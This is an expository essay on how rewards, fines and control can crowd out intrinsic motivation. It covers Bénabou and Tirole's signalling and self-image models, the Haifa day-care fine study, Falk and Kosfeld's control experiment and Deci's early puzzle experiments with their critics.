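This can be abrupt. In Bénabou and Tirole's second set of values, k is again 1, the mean v_a is 3, the mean v_y is 1, both image weights are 1, and θ is 5. People give 4 hours on average without a reward but only 1.2 hours at a reward of 0.2, and any positive reward below 1.6 produces fewer hours than no reward. If the charity instead charges its volunteers 0.2 an hour, they give 5.8 hours. Hours fall sharply around zero because that is where taking part stops costing money and starts to earn it, so long hours become a sign of wanting money rather than of not caring about it.

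Outside the laboratory, it takes a higher payment to threaten a volunteer's self-image. If he gives up an hour's wages and the payment covers only part of them, he still loses money by helping and has nothing to be ashamed of. His self-image is at risk once the payment matches what his time is worth. Subjects in a laboratory usually have nothing profitable to do with their time once they have arrived, so Bénabou and Tirole suspect that many experiments have tested the wrong range of payments.

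This result holds even if μ_a is zero, so they also apply it to puzzles and other private tasks that benefit nobody. The extension is ingenious, but it attributes a puzzle-solver's reluctance to his fear of seeming greedy and leaves out his enjoyment of puzzles, so it would be a strange explanation of why four-year-olds stop drawing.

### Stigma, publicity and refusing the money

In a yes-or-no choice such as giving blood, the benefit to a person's image depends on the gap between people's opinion of those who give and their opinion of those who don't. In the hypothetical town described earlier, the chance that a donor cared about patients fell from 80 to 60 percent once the clinic paid. For people who didn't donate, the same figures imply a chance of 20 percent with or without payment, so payment cut the gap from 60 percentage points to 40.

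In other towns, the reputation of people who stay away would also fall, sometimes by more than the donors'. Bénabou and Tirole show this with a simpler version of the model in which everyone values money equally. Suppose that concern for the cause runs from 0 to 1 and that most people are near the top. If only those above 0.5 take part, their average concern is 0.44 higher than that of the people who abstain. If a reward brings in everyone above 0.2, the gap grows to 0.56 because only the least concerned people still abstain. The reward therefore strengthens, or "crowds in", the reputational motive to take part. If most people are near the bottom instead, the same change narrows the gap from 0.44 to 0.37.

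On this reasoning, shame should reinforce legal penalties for ordinary crimes, which most people would not commit anyway, while rewards for heroic sacrifice should lose part of their effect. A reward can reduce good deeds overall only if people also differ in how much they value money.

Publicity has diminishing returns if some people care more about their image than others, because observers begin to suspect that good deeds are for show. Once publicity is high, an eightfold increase only doubles the reputational motive.

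Bénabou and Tirole show that a volunteer who wants to protect his reputation may not dare to refuse the money. In their example, some people don't care about their image and the rest care only about their image. The first group keeps the money. Refusing it would therefore reveal that a volunteer cared only about appearances, so the second group keeps it too.

### Judging oneself

In the self-image version, Bénabou and Tirole replace the outside observer with the volunteer's later self. When the volunteer decides how much to work, he feels how much he cares about the cause. Later he may forget this, but he remembers what he did and judges himself by it. He may want a good opinion of himself because it is pleasant, or because it will help him persevere with other commitments. The weights μ_a and μ_y now measure how much he cares about this opinion. They grow with the chance that he will forget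 his feelings, as they grew with publicity in the version with an outside observer.

The rest of the equations stay the same, so a reward spoils a private good deed in the same way as a public one. Taking the money in secret might save a volunteer's reputation, but not his self-image, because he knows he took it.

This requires an odd kind of memory, in which the volunteer forgets why he acted but remembers what he did and that he was paid. If he also forgot the payment, he would mistake his paid hours for unpaid ones, and being paid would not lower his self-respect.

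Bénabou and Tirole reply that people remember deeds more easily than motives. Their earlier paper on self-control, *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), cites research in which patients rated their pain during medical procedures and later gave overall assessments that did not match those ratings. People have similar trouble recalling how strong a hunger or a craving was. But deeds often leave a record, and they are harder to remember in a flattering way.

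But concern for a cause usually lasts, unlike pain or craving. A volunteer who wants to know whether he cares about the homeless can consider how he feels now, so he doesn't have to remember how he felt last March. The evidence about memory therefore supports a model of willpower better than a model of generosity.

The self-image model also doesn't explain why people would remember the payment. In their willpower model, Bénabou and Tirole allow people to forget that a temptation was easy to resist and so take more credit for resisting it. A volunteer who wants to think well of himself has the same reason to forget that he was paid. If he knew that his memory was biased in his favor, he would allow for payments he might have forgotten, so the reward would still damage his self-image, but less than if he remembered it.

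Bénabou and Tirole also reply, in a footnote to the 2006 paper, that the forgetting can be almost immediate. Psychologists would generally say that people can't separate their motives even while they are acting, and respond only to the mixture. Bénabou and Tirole treat this as mathematically the same as forgetting. The equations allow this because the number of hours a person chooses depends only on the sum v_a + v_y·y. He can act on the total motivation he feels without knowing how much of it comes from the money. This removes most of the puzzle about memory, since he considers the deed and the payment together while both are fresh.

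The volunteer must still be partly ignorant of his own motives. If he knew, when judging himself, how strongly he had felt drawn to the work, then working longer than he felt inclined to would not improve his opinion of himself. The part of him that judges must therefore lack some information that the part that acts has.

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec (2003) built this separation into *Self-Signaling and Diagnostic Utility in Everyday Decision Making*. In their model, a person gets ordinary satisfaction from the results of a choice and also "diagnostic utility", the pleasure or pain of learning from the choice what he is like. One part of him knows his tastes and chooses, while another part, something like a conscience, sees only the choice and immediately infers his tastes from it. A man can then give to a beggar and immediately feel generous, without having to forget anything. It is hard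 to establish by introspection whether real people are divided in this way, because according to the model people can't learn their own tastes by introspection.

### After the reward ends

A payment in Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 model never changes how much anyone cares about the cause. In the worked example, the concern that accounts for 4 hours is the same at every reward, and only the reputational motive shrinks. If the charity pays 7 an hour, average hours drop from 18.6 to 15.9. When it stops paying, an hour's work is again clear evidence of caring, so ρ returns to 1 and average hours return to 18.6 immediately. Bodner and Prelec's version leads to the same recovery if each choice is judged on its own, because the next unpaid good deed reveals as much as it would have without the earlier payment.

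Bénabou and Tirole present their model as a formal account of the overjustification effect, but the static version explains only part of it. It explains why people might do less while a reward is on offer. However, it also implies that the preschool children who had expected a certificate should have drawn as much as the others once the certificates were gone.

Letting people carry their beliefs about themselves into the next period is not enough by itself to repair the model. Suppose Ruth, whose v_a is 6, judges herself only by her work at a reward of 5 and concludes that her v_a is 5. A volunteer with the same interest in money but a v_a of 2 would conclude by the same reasoning that his is 3. Across the population, the average belief stays at 4, where it would have been without a reward. People who reason correctly about paid work know themselves less accurately, but they do not on average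 think that they care less, so the model still lacks the drop in belief that the self-inference view of the previous section requires.

The average can fall in several ways. People may discount more heavily than they should, as some experiments on causal judgement suggest. Researchers may also study people with more interest than most, as the preschool experimenters did when they selected children who already liked to draw. If such children start out believing they are ordinary, they learn less from a rewarded session about how unusual they are, and end up with a lower opinion of their interest than they would have after an unrewarded one. Finally, behavior may not change in proportion to belief, so that a small difference in confidence leads one person to try and another to give up.

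The willpower model works in this last way. Bénabou and Tirole imagine someone who doesn't know how strong his will is. In each of two periods, he can give in to temptation at once, or attempt something difficult, such as going without cigarettes, and find out whether he can keep it up. In the second period, the attempt is worthwhile only if he is confident enough that he will succeed. Suppose he needs to believe there is at least a 50 percent chance that he is strong-willed, and he starts at 40 percent.

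If he is free to choose in the first period, he may try anyway, since he needs less confidence then. If he holds out, he has some evidence of a strong will and may reach the 50 percent confidence he needs to try again. But if strict parents or a large enough reward make him hold out in the first period, he learns nothing about himself, because anyone would have done the same. When the parents or the reward are gone, his confidence is still 40 percent, so he doesn't try.

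This is an after-effect, even though the reward has only kept him from gaining confidence and has not lowered it. Someone who started above 50 percent would have tried in the second period anyway, so the reward does him no harm. The overjustification effect, by contrast, seems to affect people who were already keen. The willpower model is therefore more useful for thinking about diets and homework than about children who love to draw.

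*Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) brings many of these models into one framework and suggests another way a temporary reward could have lasting effects. In the framework, a person's true character stays fixed through four periods and only his beliefs about it change. He receives information about himself, may forget or distort it, acts, and finally judges himself by the act. Bénabou and Henkel state the condition that the earlier models needed, which is that he must lose access to some of what he knew when he chose. Otherwise, the act teaches him nothing new. They list crowding out among the framework's implications.

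Their framework also bears on whether people discount a paid good deed too heavily. A person who fully understands his biases can't, on average, have too high or too low an opinion of himself, but a naive person can. Bénabou and Henkel find good evidence that people are at least partly naive, but the errors they report are flattering. People remember their generous acts better than their selfish ones and accept thin excuses for their selfishness. Someone who reasons like that would be more likely to overlook the payment than to blame himself for it, which counts against a strong self-image effect.

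The effect can last because people invest according to what they believe about themselves. Drawing on the model in Bénabou and Tirole's *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), Bénabou and Henkel describe how a person who sees herself as devoted to a group invests in it, for example by making friends there. The more friends she has, the more it matters to her to believe in her devotion, and the stronger that belief, the more she invests. Her commitments can escalate until they leave her worse off.

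A reward might set off the same process in reverse. If a volunteer is paid, her work gives her less evidence of her devotion. She may then make fewer friends at the charity, and so have less reason to return once the pay stops. Her concern for the cause would not have changed, but a researcher who only counted her hours would probably conclude that it had faded.

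## The informed-principal model of rewards

In the self-image model, a payment matters because it changes what a person can learn about his character from his own actions. But the payer may also have a reason for offering the payment that the recipient does not know. A girl whose father promises her ten dollars for reading a book may wonder why he thinks she needs to be paid. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2003) asked what a rational person should conclude from such an offer, and what a payer who foresees that conclusion should do. They call this reasoning the "looking-glass self", after the sociologist Charles Cooley, who wrote in 1902 that people learn about themselves by taking other people's point of view.

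### What the teacher knows

Suppose a teacher (the principal) wants a pupil (the agent) to attempt a task. If he succeeds, he gains V and she gains W. Trying costs him c in effort and boredom, and an attempt succeeds with probability θ, which has nothing to do with the θ of the previous section. Events happen in this order:

1. The teacher learns how unpleasant the task is, or how likely the pupil is to succeed.
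2. She offers a bonus b, which she will pay if he succeeds.
3. The pupil sees the offer and forms a rough impression of his own, from friends, from similar tasks or from his first few minutes of work.
4. He decides whether to try.

He should try if θ(V + b) is at least c. If he knew both θ and c, a larger bonus could only encourage him. If he doesn't know one of them, he has to estimate it, and the bonus is evidence about its value. In the main version of the model, from 2003, he doesn't know the cost, c. An earlier version, in Bénabou and Tirole's *Self-Confidence and Social Interactions* (2000), has the same results but makes the chance of success, θ, the unknown.

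Suppose the effort of trying is a loss of 1 to the pupil, and success is worth 2 to him and 1.5 to the teacher. Able pupils succeed with probability 0.6 and less able ones with probability 0.4. An able pupil who knows his ability expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from trying, so he needs no bonus. A less able one expects only 0.8, so he needs a bonus of 0.5 for success, which raises his expected gain to 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.

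The teacher would not keep to a policy of offering 0.5 to the less able pupils and nothing to the rest. Under that policy, any pupil offered nothing would conclude that he was able, and would try. She could then offer nothing to a less able pupil and expect 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 from him instead of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Bénabou and Tirole show that in equilibrium she randomises, offering the bonus to some of the less able pupils and nothing to others. A pupil offered nothing therefore can't be sure that he is able, and he gives up if his own impression is discouraging enough.

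For example, suppose half the pupils are able, and each pupil's impression is a score s between 0 and 1. The density of s is 2s among the able and 2(1 − s) among the less able, so high scores are more common among the able. Unrewarded pupils then give up if their score is below about 0.18.

| Pupil and offer | Share of all pupils | Chance of trying | Chance of succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able, no bonus | 50% | 97% | 58% |
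| Less able, no bonus | 11% | 67% | 27% |
| Less able, bonus of 0.5 | 39% | 100% | 40% |

The teacher never offers 0.5 to an able pupil, so anyone who gets that offer learns that he is less able. He tries while the bonus lasts and stops when she withdraws it, because his average gain from trying is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is less than the 1 he gives up in effort. Two-thirds of the less able pupils who never got an offer do try, and they may continue until repeated failure discourages them. The bonus therefore reduces effort after it ends. This hurts the teacher, but the less able pupil is better off knowing the truth, because he would lose 0.2 on average by trying without a bonus.

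### Why the larger reward is bad news

Bénabou and Tirole's first proposition generalizes the point to any number of possible costs. Among the rewards that principals offer in equilibrium, a larger one produces more effort while it lasts, but it also goes with a worse task, so the agent lowers his opinion of the task.

A larger reward that a principal chooses to pay must produce more effort than a smaller one would, because otherwise the principal would pay the smaller one.

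To show that the larger reward goes with the worse task, they compare a principal whose task has a low cost, c₁, with one whose task has a high cost, c₂. The first chooses the reward b₁ and the second chooses b₂. Write P(b | c) for the chance that an agent works when the reward is b and the true cost is c. Each principal could have offered the other's reward and preferred her own, and it follows that

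P(b₁ | c₁) / P(b₂ | c₁) ≥ (W − b₂) / (W − b₁) ≥ P(b₁ | c₂) / P(b₂ | c₂)

Moving from b₁ to b₂ must therefore raise effort by at least as large a proportion on the unpleasant task as on the pleasant one. If good impressions are relatively more common when the task is pleasant, only an increase in the reward does this. Most people facing a pleasant task have a good impression of it and would work anyway, so extra money buys little extra effort. The table shows the same pattern for ability. A bonus of 0.5 costs the teacher a third of her gain from each success. It would raise an able pupil's chance of trying only from 97 to 100 percent, but it raises a less able pupil's from 67 to 100.

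In this model, a reward that the principal chose in her own interest never reduces effort while it is on offer, although the bad news it conveys can make it less effective. Net crowding out during the reward can occur only if the principal made a mistake or someone else set the reward for her.

The after-effect gives principals a reason to be sparing with rewards. Once a parent has paid for homework, the child expects payment next time, perhaps a larger one. Anton Suvorov (2003) extended the model to two periods and found that a principal offers less in the first period if they will still be there in the second. The agent also has a reason to look bored, hoping for a bigger bonus later.

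The best reward can even be negative. Bénabou and Tirole illustrate this with Tom Sawyer, who has to whitewash a fence and gets other boys to pay him for a turn. Because they have to pay, the boys conclude that whitewashing must be fun. Fully rational boys would have been harder to fool, since Tom wanted to get rid of the job whether it was fun or not.

Threats work the same way. A parent who threatens a harsh punishment for smoking gives a teenager reason to think smoking is attractive. The threat may keep him from smoking at home but make him more eager to smoke where nobody can catch him.

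### Trust and profitability

In what Bénabou and Tirole call the trust effect, the teacher offers the less able pupil a bonus because she doubts his motivation. What she knows about him bears only on whether he will want to try, and when she has bad news about his ability, she expects him to have a discouraging impression of it too. The effect requires her to be unsure what he believes. If she could predict exactly which bonuses would get him to try, she would choose the smallest of these whatever she knew about his ability, so he could learn nothing from her choice.

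A profitability effect arises when the principal's information changes how much she gains from a policy, even if the agent's effort stays the same. For example, an employer may gain more from giving independence to a talented employee than to a mediocre one, so employees can take independence as a sign that she thinks they are talented.

A fixed wage, paid whether or not the agent succeeds, can raise his confidence where a bonus would lower it. Suppose that pupils have no impression of their own ability, which removes the trust effect. The teacher can offer an able pupil 0.2 in advance and no bonus. He then believes that he is able, and she expects 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.7. If she made the same offer to a less able pupil, she would expect 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.4, which is no more than she gets by offering him the bonus of 0.5. She has nothing to gain by flattering him, so an able pupil can believe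 the offer. This works only when the teacher's private information is about ability. If she knows only whether the task is dull or fun, the advance costs her the same relative to her gain in both cases, so the pupil can't infer from the offer which it is.

### When a reward is good news

In this model, a reward crowds out motivation only if the principal both knows something about the task or the agent that the agent doesn't and is more willing to offer a reward when what she knows is bad news. The second condition is called the sorting condition.

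In this model, rewards have hidden costs only when the person offering them has private information, which may explain why people argue less about these costs in schools than in workplaces. Children know little about their own talents and keep meeting new subjects. A firm usually offers the same contract to everyone with the same job, so the offer reveals nothing about any one worker's ability, and much of what it implies about the job is common knowledge.

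When the sorting condition reverses, a reward crowds motivation in. If a firm puts a manager in charge of a new division and therefore moves her from a fixed salary to performance pay, she learns that the firm thinks well of her. The same can happen when people learn a task by doing it and talented people learn faster. A principal would waste money encouraging someone with no talent, so offering a reward implies that the agent has some.

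An unpromised reward can also be good news. An assistant professor who gets an unexpectedly early promotion learns that her work was better than she thought, or that the department values it more. She can't suspect the department of using the promotion to get her to do the work, since she had already done it. Both this account and the self-inference view would explain why a surprise certificate did not reduce the preschool children's interest in drawing.

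### Why correlations mislead

The bonus raises a less able pupil's chance of success from 27 to 40 percent, but an outsider who knew only who received a bonus and who succeeded would think it did harm. In the table, 40 percent of the pupils with a bonus succeed, compared with about 52 percent of those without one, because the teacher offers bonuses to the pupils who would otherwise do worst.

Surveys of schools or firms may therefore exaggerate crowding out, so researchers assign rewards at random. But random assignment complicates a test of this model. If the subjects know that their reward was set by chance, they have nothing to infer from it. If they don't know, they may mistakenly take it as a sign of what the experimenter thinks and lose interest as a result.

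### News about the task and news about oneself

In the informed-principal model, the pupil draws his conclusions from the teacher's choice to offer a reward, so he can learn from the offer before he has done anything, even if he turns it down. In self-inference, he draws them from his own actions. If an open lottery decides who is offered the bonus, the offer no longer reflects the teacher's choice, so the informed-principal model predicts that the pupil's interest should remain intact. The lottery should not prevent self-inference, because he can still see himself working for money.

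What people infer about a task from a reward also persists after the reward ends, unless experience corrects it, whereas the loss of reputation in Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 model ends with the reward. The role of experience makes the model hard to apply to Deci's puzzle experiments, because the subjects had already worked on the puzzles before the free-choice period began. They knew by then whether they liked puzzles, so the experimenter's opinion should have mattered little to them. Bénabou and Tirole reply that the burden of doing a task may vary from one occasion to the next, or that its benefits may appear only much later. This reply is convincing for a course of study but less so for puzzles done in an afternoon.

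They also suggest a way to combine the two kinds of inference. A writer halfway through a book may forget why she thought the effort worthwhile but remember that nobody was paying her much. She can infer that she found the earlier books rewarding, and keep writing.

### Control as a sign of distrust

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, reports the best-known experiment on what people infer from a principal's choice. The agent had 120 points and could give any number of them to the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the amount up to him or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the session. Each agent decided in advance what he would give in each case.

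| Minimum available | Average gift if the principal imposed it | Average gift if she did not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 |

The minimum stopped selfish agents from giving nothing, but more generous agents gave less when the principal imposed it. With a minimum of 5, control halved what she received. Most principals seem to have anticipated this, since the working paper *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004) reports that they usually left the agent free. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust. They also complained of losing their freedom to choose, which the autonomy view would predict.

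The size of the effect is in doubt. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) ran three replications of the sessions with the two lower minimums, using 364 students in all. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, they report that their results largely conflict with the original ones and that the hidden costs they found were mostly small.

The experiment is also not a very direct test of the 2003 model. The agents knew exactly what each point cost them, so the principal knew nothing about the task or their ability that they didn't. Imposing a minimum could reveal only what she expected of people or what kind of person she was, and economists have modeled each case.

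In *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm and the Hidden Costs of Incentive Schemes*, Dirk Sliwka (2007) assumes that some people are selfish, some are fair, and some are conformists who behave fairly only if they think enough others do. The principal knows better than the conformists do how common fairness is. If she relies on strong incentives, they conclude that most people are selfish and become selfish too.

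In *Pride and Prejudice* (2008), Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson assume instead that people want esteem, and want it most from those they respect. An agent who is controlled or offered a bonus may conclude that the principal isn't worth impressing. In both models the agent learns about other people or the principal from the offer, so he needn't change his mind about the task.

### The day-care fine

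A penalty can also teach people how lenient the principal is. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with the children when parents came late. The contract specified the closing time but no penalty for lateness. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who arrived more than ten minutes late were charged 10 shekels per child (about $2.70, less than a babysitter earned in an hour). The researchers removed the fine after twelve weeks without explanation and kept counting for another four.

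| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The first of Gneezy and Rustichini's two explanations is that parents hadn't known what the owner would do if they were late too often, and thought she might even exclude their child. When she announced a small fine, they concluded that she was a mild person and that the fine was the worst they had to fear. They tested this over the next few weeks by coming late, and found that nothing else happened. Removing the fine didn't make her seem any stricter, so they went on coming late.

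The second explanation is about social norms. Parents had felt that they shouldn't take advantage of a teacher's kindness, and the fine turned her extra time into something they could buy. This explanation alone implies that parents would become more considerate once the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini therefore add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", which fits the facts but looks ad hoc. They admit that they can't tell from their data which of the two explanations is right.

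Lateness rose while the fine was in force. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, an incentive that a principal chooses in her own interest cannot have this effect. But the researchers chose this fine, and the parents could not have known that, because the notice they saw was signed by the manager. The centres may therefore have sent a signal that a shrewd owner would have avoided.

The result is famous, but not everyone believes it. Ariel Rubinstein, an Israeli game theorist, looked into how the researchers had collected the data. In remarks quoted by the economics website Econlib in 2005, he objected that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers.

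Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) responded in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* by repeating the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks, and they arranged for Rubinstein to be able to call the managers. Lateness again rose in the six centres with a fine, and rose further after they removed it. This time they had figures for each family, and the families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness most. If the fine worked by removing scruples, one might have expected the punctual families to change more, since they presumably had more scruples to lose, but they may just have had less need to be late.

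A fine had the opposite effect in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups at its 32 children's centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, after the town began to fine parents. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could still exclude a child as a last resort. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained how lateness affected the staff. A before-and-after comparison in one town can't show which of these features mattered. But the threat of exclusion fits Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation, because parents in Asnières had no reason to think a fine was the worst that could happen.

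### Incentives that nobody chose

If people react to what an incentive implies about the principal who chose it, they should react less when someone else chose it. Falk and Kosfeld tested this with another group of agents, for whom the experimenters rather than the principal set the minimum of 10. These agents gave considerably more than those whose principal had imposed the same minimum. This is somewhat hard to explain on the autonomy view, since both groups had equally little freedom.

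Daniel Houser, Erte Xiao, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith (2008) reached the opposite conclusion in *When Punishment Fails*. An investor sent money to a trustee and asked for some of it back. In some sessions the investor could threaten a penalty for returning too little, and in others chance decided whether the trustee faced the threat. When the investor asked for a lot relative to the penalty, most threatened trustees returned nothing, whether the investor or chance had imposed the threat. Since a random threat revealed nothing about the investor, the threat itself must have changed how trustees thought about the decision.

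The investors had no special knowledge to reveal in any case. Roberto Galbiati, Karl Schlag and Joël van der Weele (2013), in *Sanctions that Signal*, used a game in which players do best by matching each other's effort. In some sessions the experimenters introduced a sanction for low effort, and in others another subject, who had seen the players' earlier effort, decided whether to introduce it. When that subject chose the sanction, cooperative players took it as a sign that others had been making little effort, and this cancelled the sanction's incentive effect on them.

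*Bad News*, by Andrei Bremzen, Elena Khokhlova, Anton Suvorov and Jeroen van de Ven (2015), is the most direct test of Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 model. The principals knew how difficult a task was and the agents did not. Most agents correctly took a high reward as a sign that the task was difficult. This discouraged them, but the money also encouraged them, as the model predicts.

All of these experiments except Falk and Kosfeld's fit the condition that the principal must have private information. Who chose the incentive mattered when the chooser knew more than the players, but not in Houser's game, where the chooser knew nothing useful. Falk and Kosfeld's principals had no private information either, yet their agents still minded who had imposed the minimum. Those agents may have cared what the principal thought of them.

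## Autonomy theory, its critics and the laboratory evidence

In Bénabou and Tirole's models, a reward serves as evidence about the recipient or the task. The autonomy view requires only that the reward feel controlling, not that people infer anything from it. Its main advocates, the University of Rochester psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, hold that acting from choice is part of what makes an activity satisfying, so people are less drawn to an activity they have felt pushed into, even after the reward has ended.

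### Origins and pawns

When Deci wrote his doctoral dissertation around 1970, most experimental psychologists explained behaviour by reinforcement. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019), a history of his first experiments, describes what psychologists at the time expected payment to do. Behaviourists thought people would do an activity more often while they were paid for it and return to their old level when the payments stopped. Theorists of work motivation thought intrinsic and extrinsic motives add together. Neither group expected an activity to fall below its starting level.

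Rats and monkeys explore and play without reward, and in 1950 Harlow and Gately each observed that rewards could disrupt such activities in primates. If this is the same effect as in people, it cannot depend on self-inference, since a monkey presumably does not conclude that it works for food. But the food may only have distracted the monkeys.

Deci took up two ideas about why unrewarded activities are satisfying. Robert White (1959) had proposed that animals and people need to affect their surroundings. Richard de Charms (1968) added that people want to be the "origin" of what they do and dislike feeling like a "pawn" moved by outside forces. De Charms suspected that grades and other rewards turn people from origins into pawns.

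Deci's cognitive evaluation theory holds that every reward has a controlling aspect and an informational one. A music teacher who pays a pupil for each hour of practice gives him an outside reason to practise, and he may come to feel that the money controls when he plays. If she tells him that his phrasing has improved, he learns that he is competent, which should make him keener to play. A prize for playing well both controls and informs him, so its effect depends on which aspect he notices more.

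The theory therefore predicts different effects for different rewards. Payment for doing or finishing a task should reduce interest. Payment for doing it well should be less harmful, because it also tells people that they are good at it. Rewards that people do not expect, or that they get just for turning up, should do little harm. Praise should help unless it sounds like an instruction, as when a teacher tells a pupil that he has done as he should. Deci and Ryan later expanded the theory into self-determination theory, a general account of motivation that adds a third need, for connection with other people.

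### The puzzle experiments

Deci (1971), in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, reported two laboratory experiments with 24 people each and one workplace experiment. The laboratory task was the Soma cube, seven pieces that fit together into many shapes. Students came for three sessions on different days and tried to copy shapes from drawings. In the second session, Deci offered half of them a dollar for each shape they completed. In the third, he told them there was only enough money to pay for one day. The other students never heard about payment.

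The free-choice period came in the middle of each session and lasted eight minutes. The table held more puzzles and some magazines, including *Time*, *The New Yorker* and *Playboy*. According to *Monetary Reward Damages Intrinsic Drive*, a summary by the consultancy Zviran, both groups played with the puzzle for about three and a half to four minutes on the first day. The paid students played for about five minutes on the day they were paid and three minutes or less on the last day.

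Zviran reports that the unpaid students played as long as before or slightly longer on the last day, while Ryan and colleagues report that their time fell, but less than the paid students' time did. Both accounts support Deci's hypothesis, although the difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

In the workplace experiment, Deci posed as a supervisor at a student newspaper, where two teams of four wrote headlines. After four weeks he began to pay one team 50 cents a headline, and three weeks later he told its members that the money had run out. He measured interest by how fast each team wrote. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team improved little after the payments stopped and was absent somewhat more often.

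In the last experiment, Deci replaced the money with praise. He told students who solved a puzzle that they had done very well and that many others had failed. He told those who failed that the puzzle was very hard and that they had been making good progress. The praised students kept up their interest over the three sessions, while students who weren't praised became less interested.

Deci's next experiments, in 1972, were simpler, with each student coming once and the free period following the work. As before, students who expected payment for each puzzle played less than unpaid students, but those who received a flat two dollars for taking part played about as much as the unpaid students. Unexpectedly, praise raised the interest of men but not of women.

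Bobby Calder and Barry Staw, then at the University of Illinois, soon questioned these experiments in *The Interaction of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (1973). They argued that the paid students had probably worked harder at the puzzles, so they may just have been tired of them. The students' ratings of how much they enjoyed the puzzles also showed no difference between the groups. Calder and Staw set the newspaper experiment aside because half of the unpaid team had dropped out and nobody knew whether writing headlines faster meant being more interested.

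The critics' most awkward point is about when students were paid. In one of the 1972 experiments, Deci gave some students their earnings before the free period instead of after it. Being paid beforehand should make the reward more noticeable and so reduce intrinsic motivation more, yet these students played with the puzzles more than the unpaid ones did. Deci suggested that they felt overpaid and kept working to make up for it. That may be true, but neither his theory nor self-inference predicted the result.

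Ryan and colleagues, who defend the theory, concede that the 1971 paper's data were weak and that it would very likely not be published today. They attribute its influence to the free-choice period and to the theory.

### How far the theory differs from self-inference

Deci's early explanation was close to Bem's. He wrote that paid students re-evaluate an activity and come to see that "it is motivated by the money", which is an inference about the cause of their own behaviour. He and Ryan only later emphasised a frustrated need. Calder and Staw complained that researchers were confusing how motivated a person believes he is with how motivated he actually is. According to self-inference models, the belief changes and this reduces the motivation. On the later autonomy view, the reward can reduce motivation directly, whatever the person believes.

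In *The Self-Perception of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, Calder (1975) found partial support for self-perception theory in an experiment in which 40 male students completed interesting or dull puzzles, with or without payment. As the theory predicts, the effect of payment on satisfaction depended on how interesting the puzzles were. The students' behavior showed the same pattern, but only as a trend.

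Evidence that fits the autonomy view better comes from keeping the reward the same and changing how people receive it. Ryan, Valerie Mims and Richard Koestner (1983) found that praise raised interest when it informed people of how they had done, but not when its wording pressured them. Neither kind of praise is a good explanation for why someone solved a puzzle, so self-inference does little to explain the difference.

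Toddlers also pose a difficulty for self-inference. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) studied children of about 20 months, who tried to help an adult reach a dropped object nearly nine times in ten. Each time they helped, the adult gave some of them a cube that worked a musical toy, praised others and did not respond to the rest. When the adult later stopped giving anything, the toddlers who had received cubes helped less than both other groups. Children can't discount one cause in favour of another until they are several years older, at least when researchers test them in words. The toddlers may well have helped less because they felt controlled, or simply because they missed the cube.

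Autonomy theory holds that rewards reduce interest by making people feel less free or less competent. If so, measures of these feelings should change with interest, but some experiments have found otherwise. Judith Harackiewicz, George Manderlink and Carol Sansone (1984) rewarded people for playing pinball and found changes in interest without matching changes in either feeling. Robert Eisenberger, Linda Rhoades and Judy Cameron (1999) even found that pay for good performance made people feel more self-determined. They argued that someone who offers a reward concedes that the other person is free to refuse it. This argument is reasonable for a student given a puzzle, though a salaried employee in a bonus scheme may doubt how free he is.

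### Frey's version for economists

Frey added the psychologists' result to the economist's description of what a person wants. Rebitzer and Taylor (2010), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motives*, explain how economists usually do this. In the simplest standard model, an employee's satisfaction is his pay minus his effort. A behavioural model adds a psychological motive to his satisfaction and leaves the rest unchanged. Rebitzer and Taylor call such assumptions more realistic but also "ad hoc".

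For example, suppose an employee gets a payment b and an intrinsic satisfaction m from each unit of effort e, and that effort costs him e²/2. He does best to choose

e = b + m

and if m is fixed, every increase in pay raises effort by the same amount. Frey's assumption is that m itself depends on the payment. In the simplest case m = m₀ − λb, where m₀ is his satisfaction without pay and λ measures how much of it each unit of pay destroys. His effort is then

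e = m₀ + (1 − λ)b

If m₀ is 4 and the payment is 2, he exerts 6 units of effort when λ is zero, 5 when it is 0.5 and 3 when it is 1.5. Crowding out is partial in the second case and net in the third, where he exerts less effort than he would unpaid. Frey would make λ negative when people feel that a payment supports them, so the payment crowds motivation in.

Bénabou and Tirole objected that this approach assumes the change in preferences without explaining where it comes from. A researcher can choose λ to fit any result, but the equation cannot predict whether a lottery prize does as much harm as a payment the boss chose, or whether m returns to m₀ when the payment ends. In Bénabou and Tirole's own models, the corresponding numbers follow from what people know and what they want others to think.

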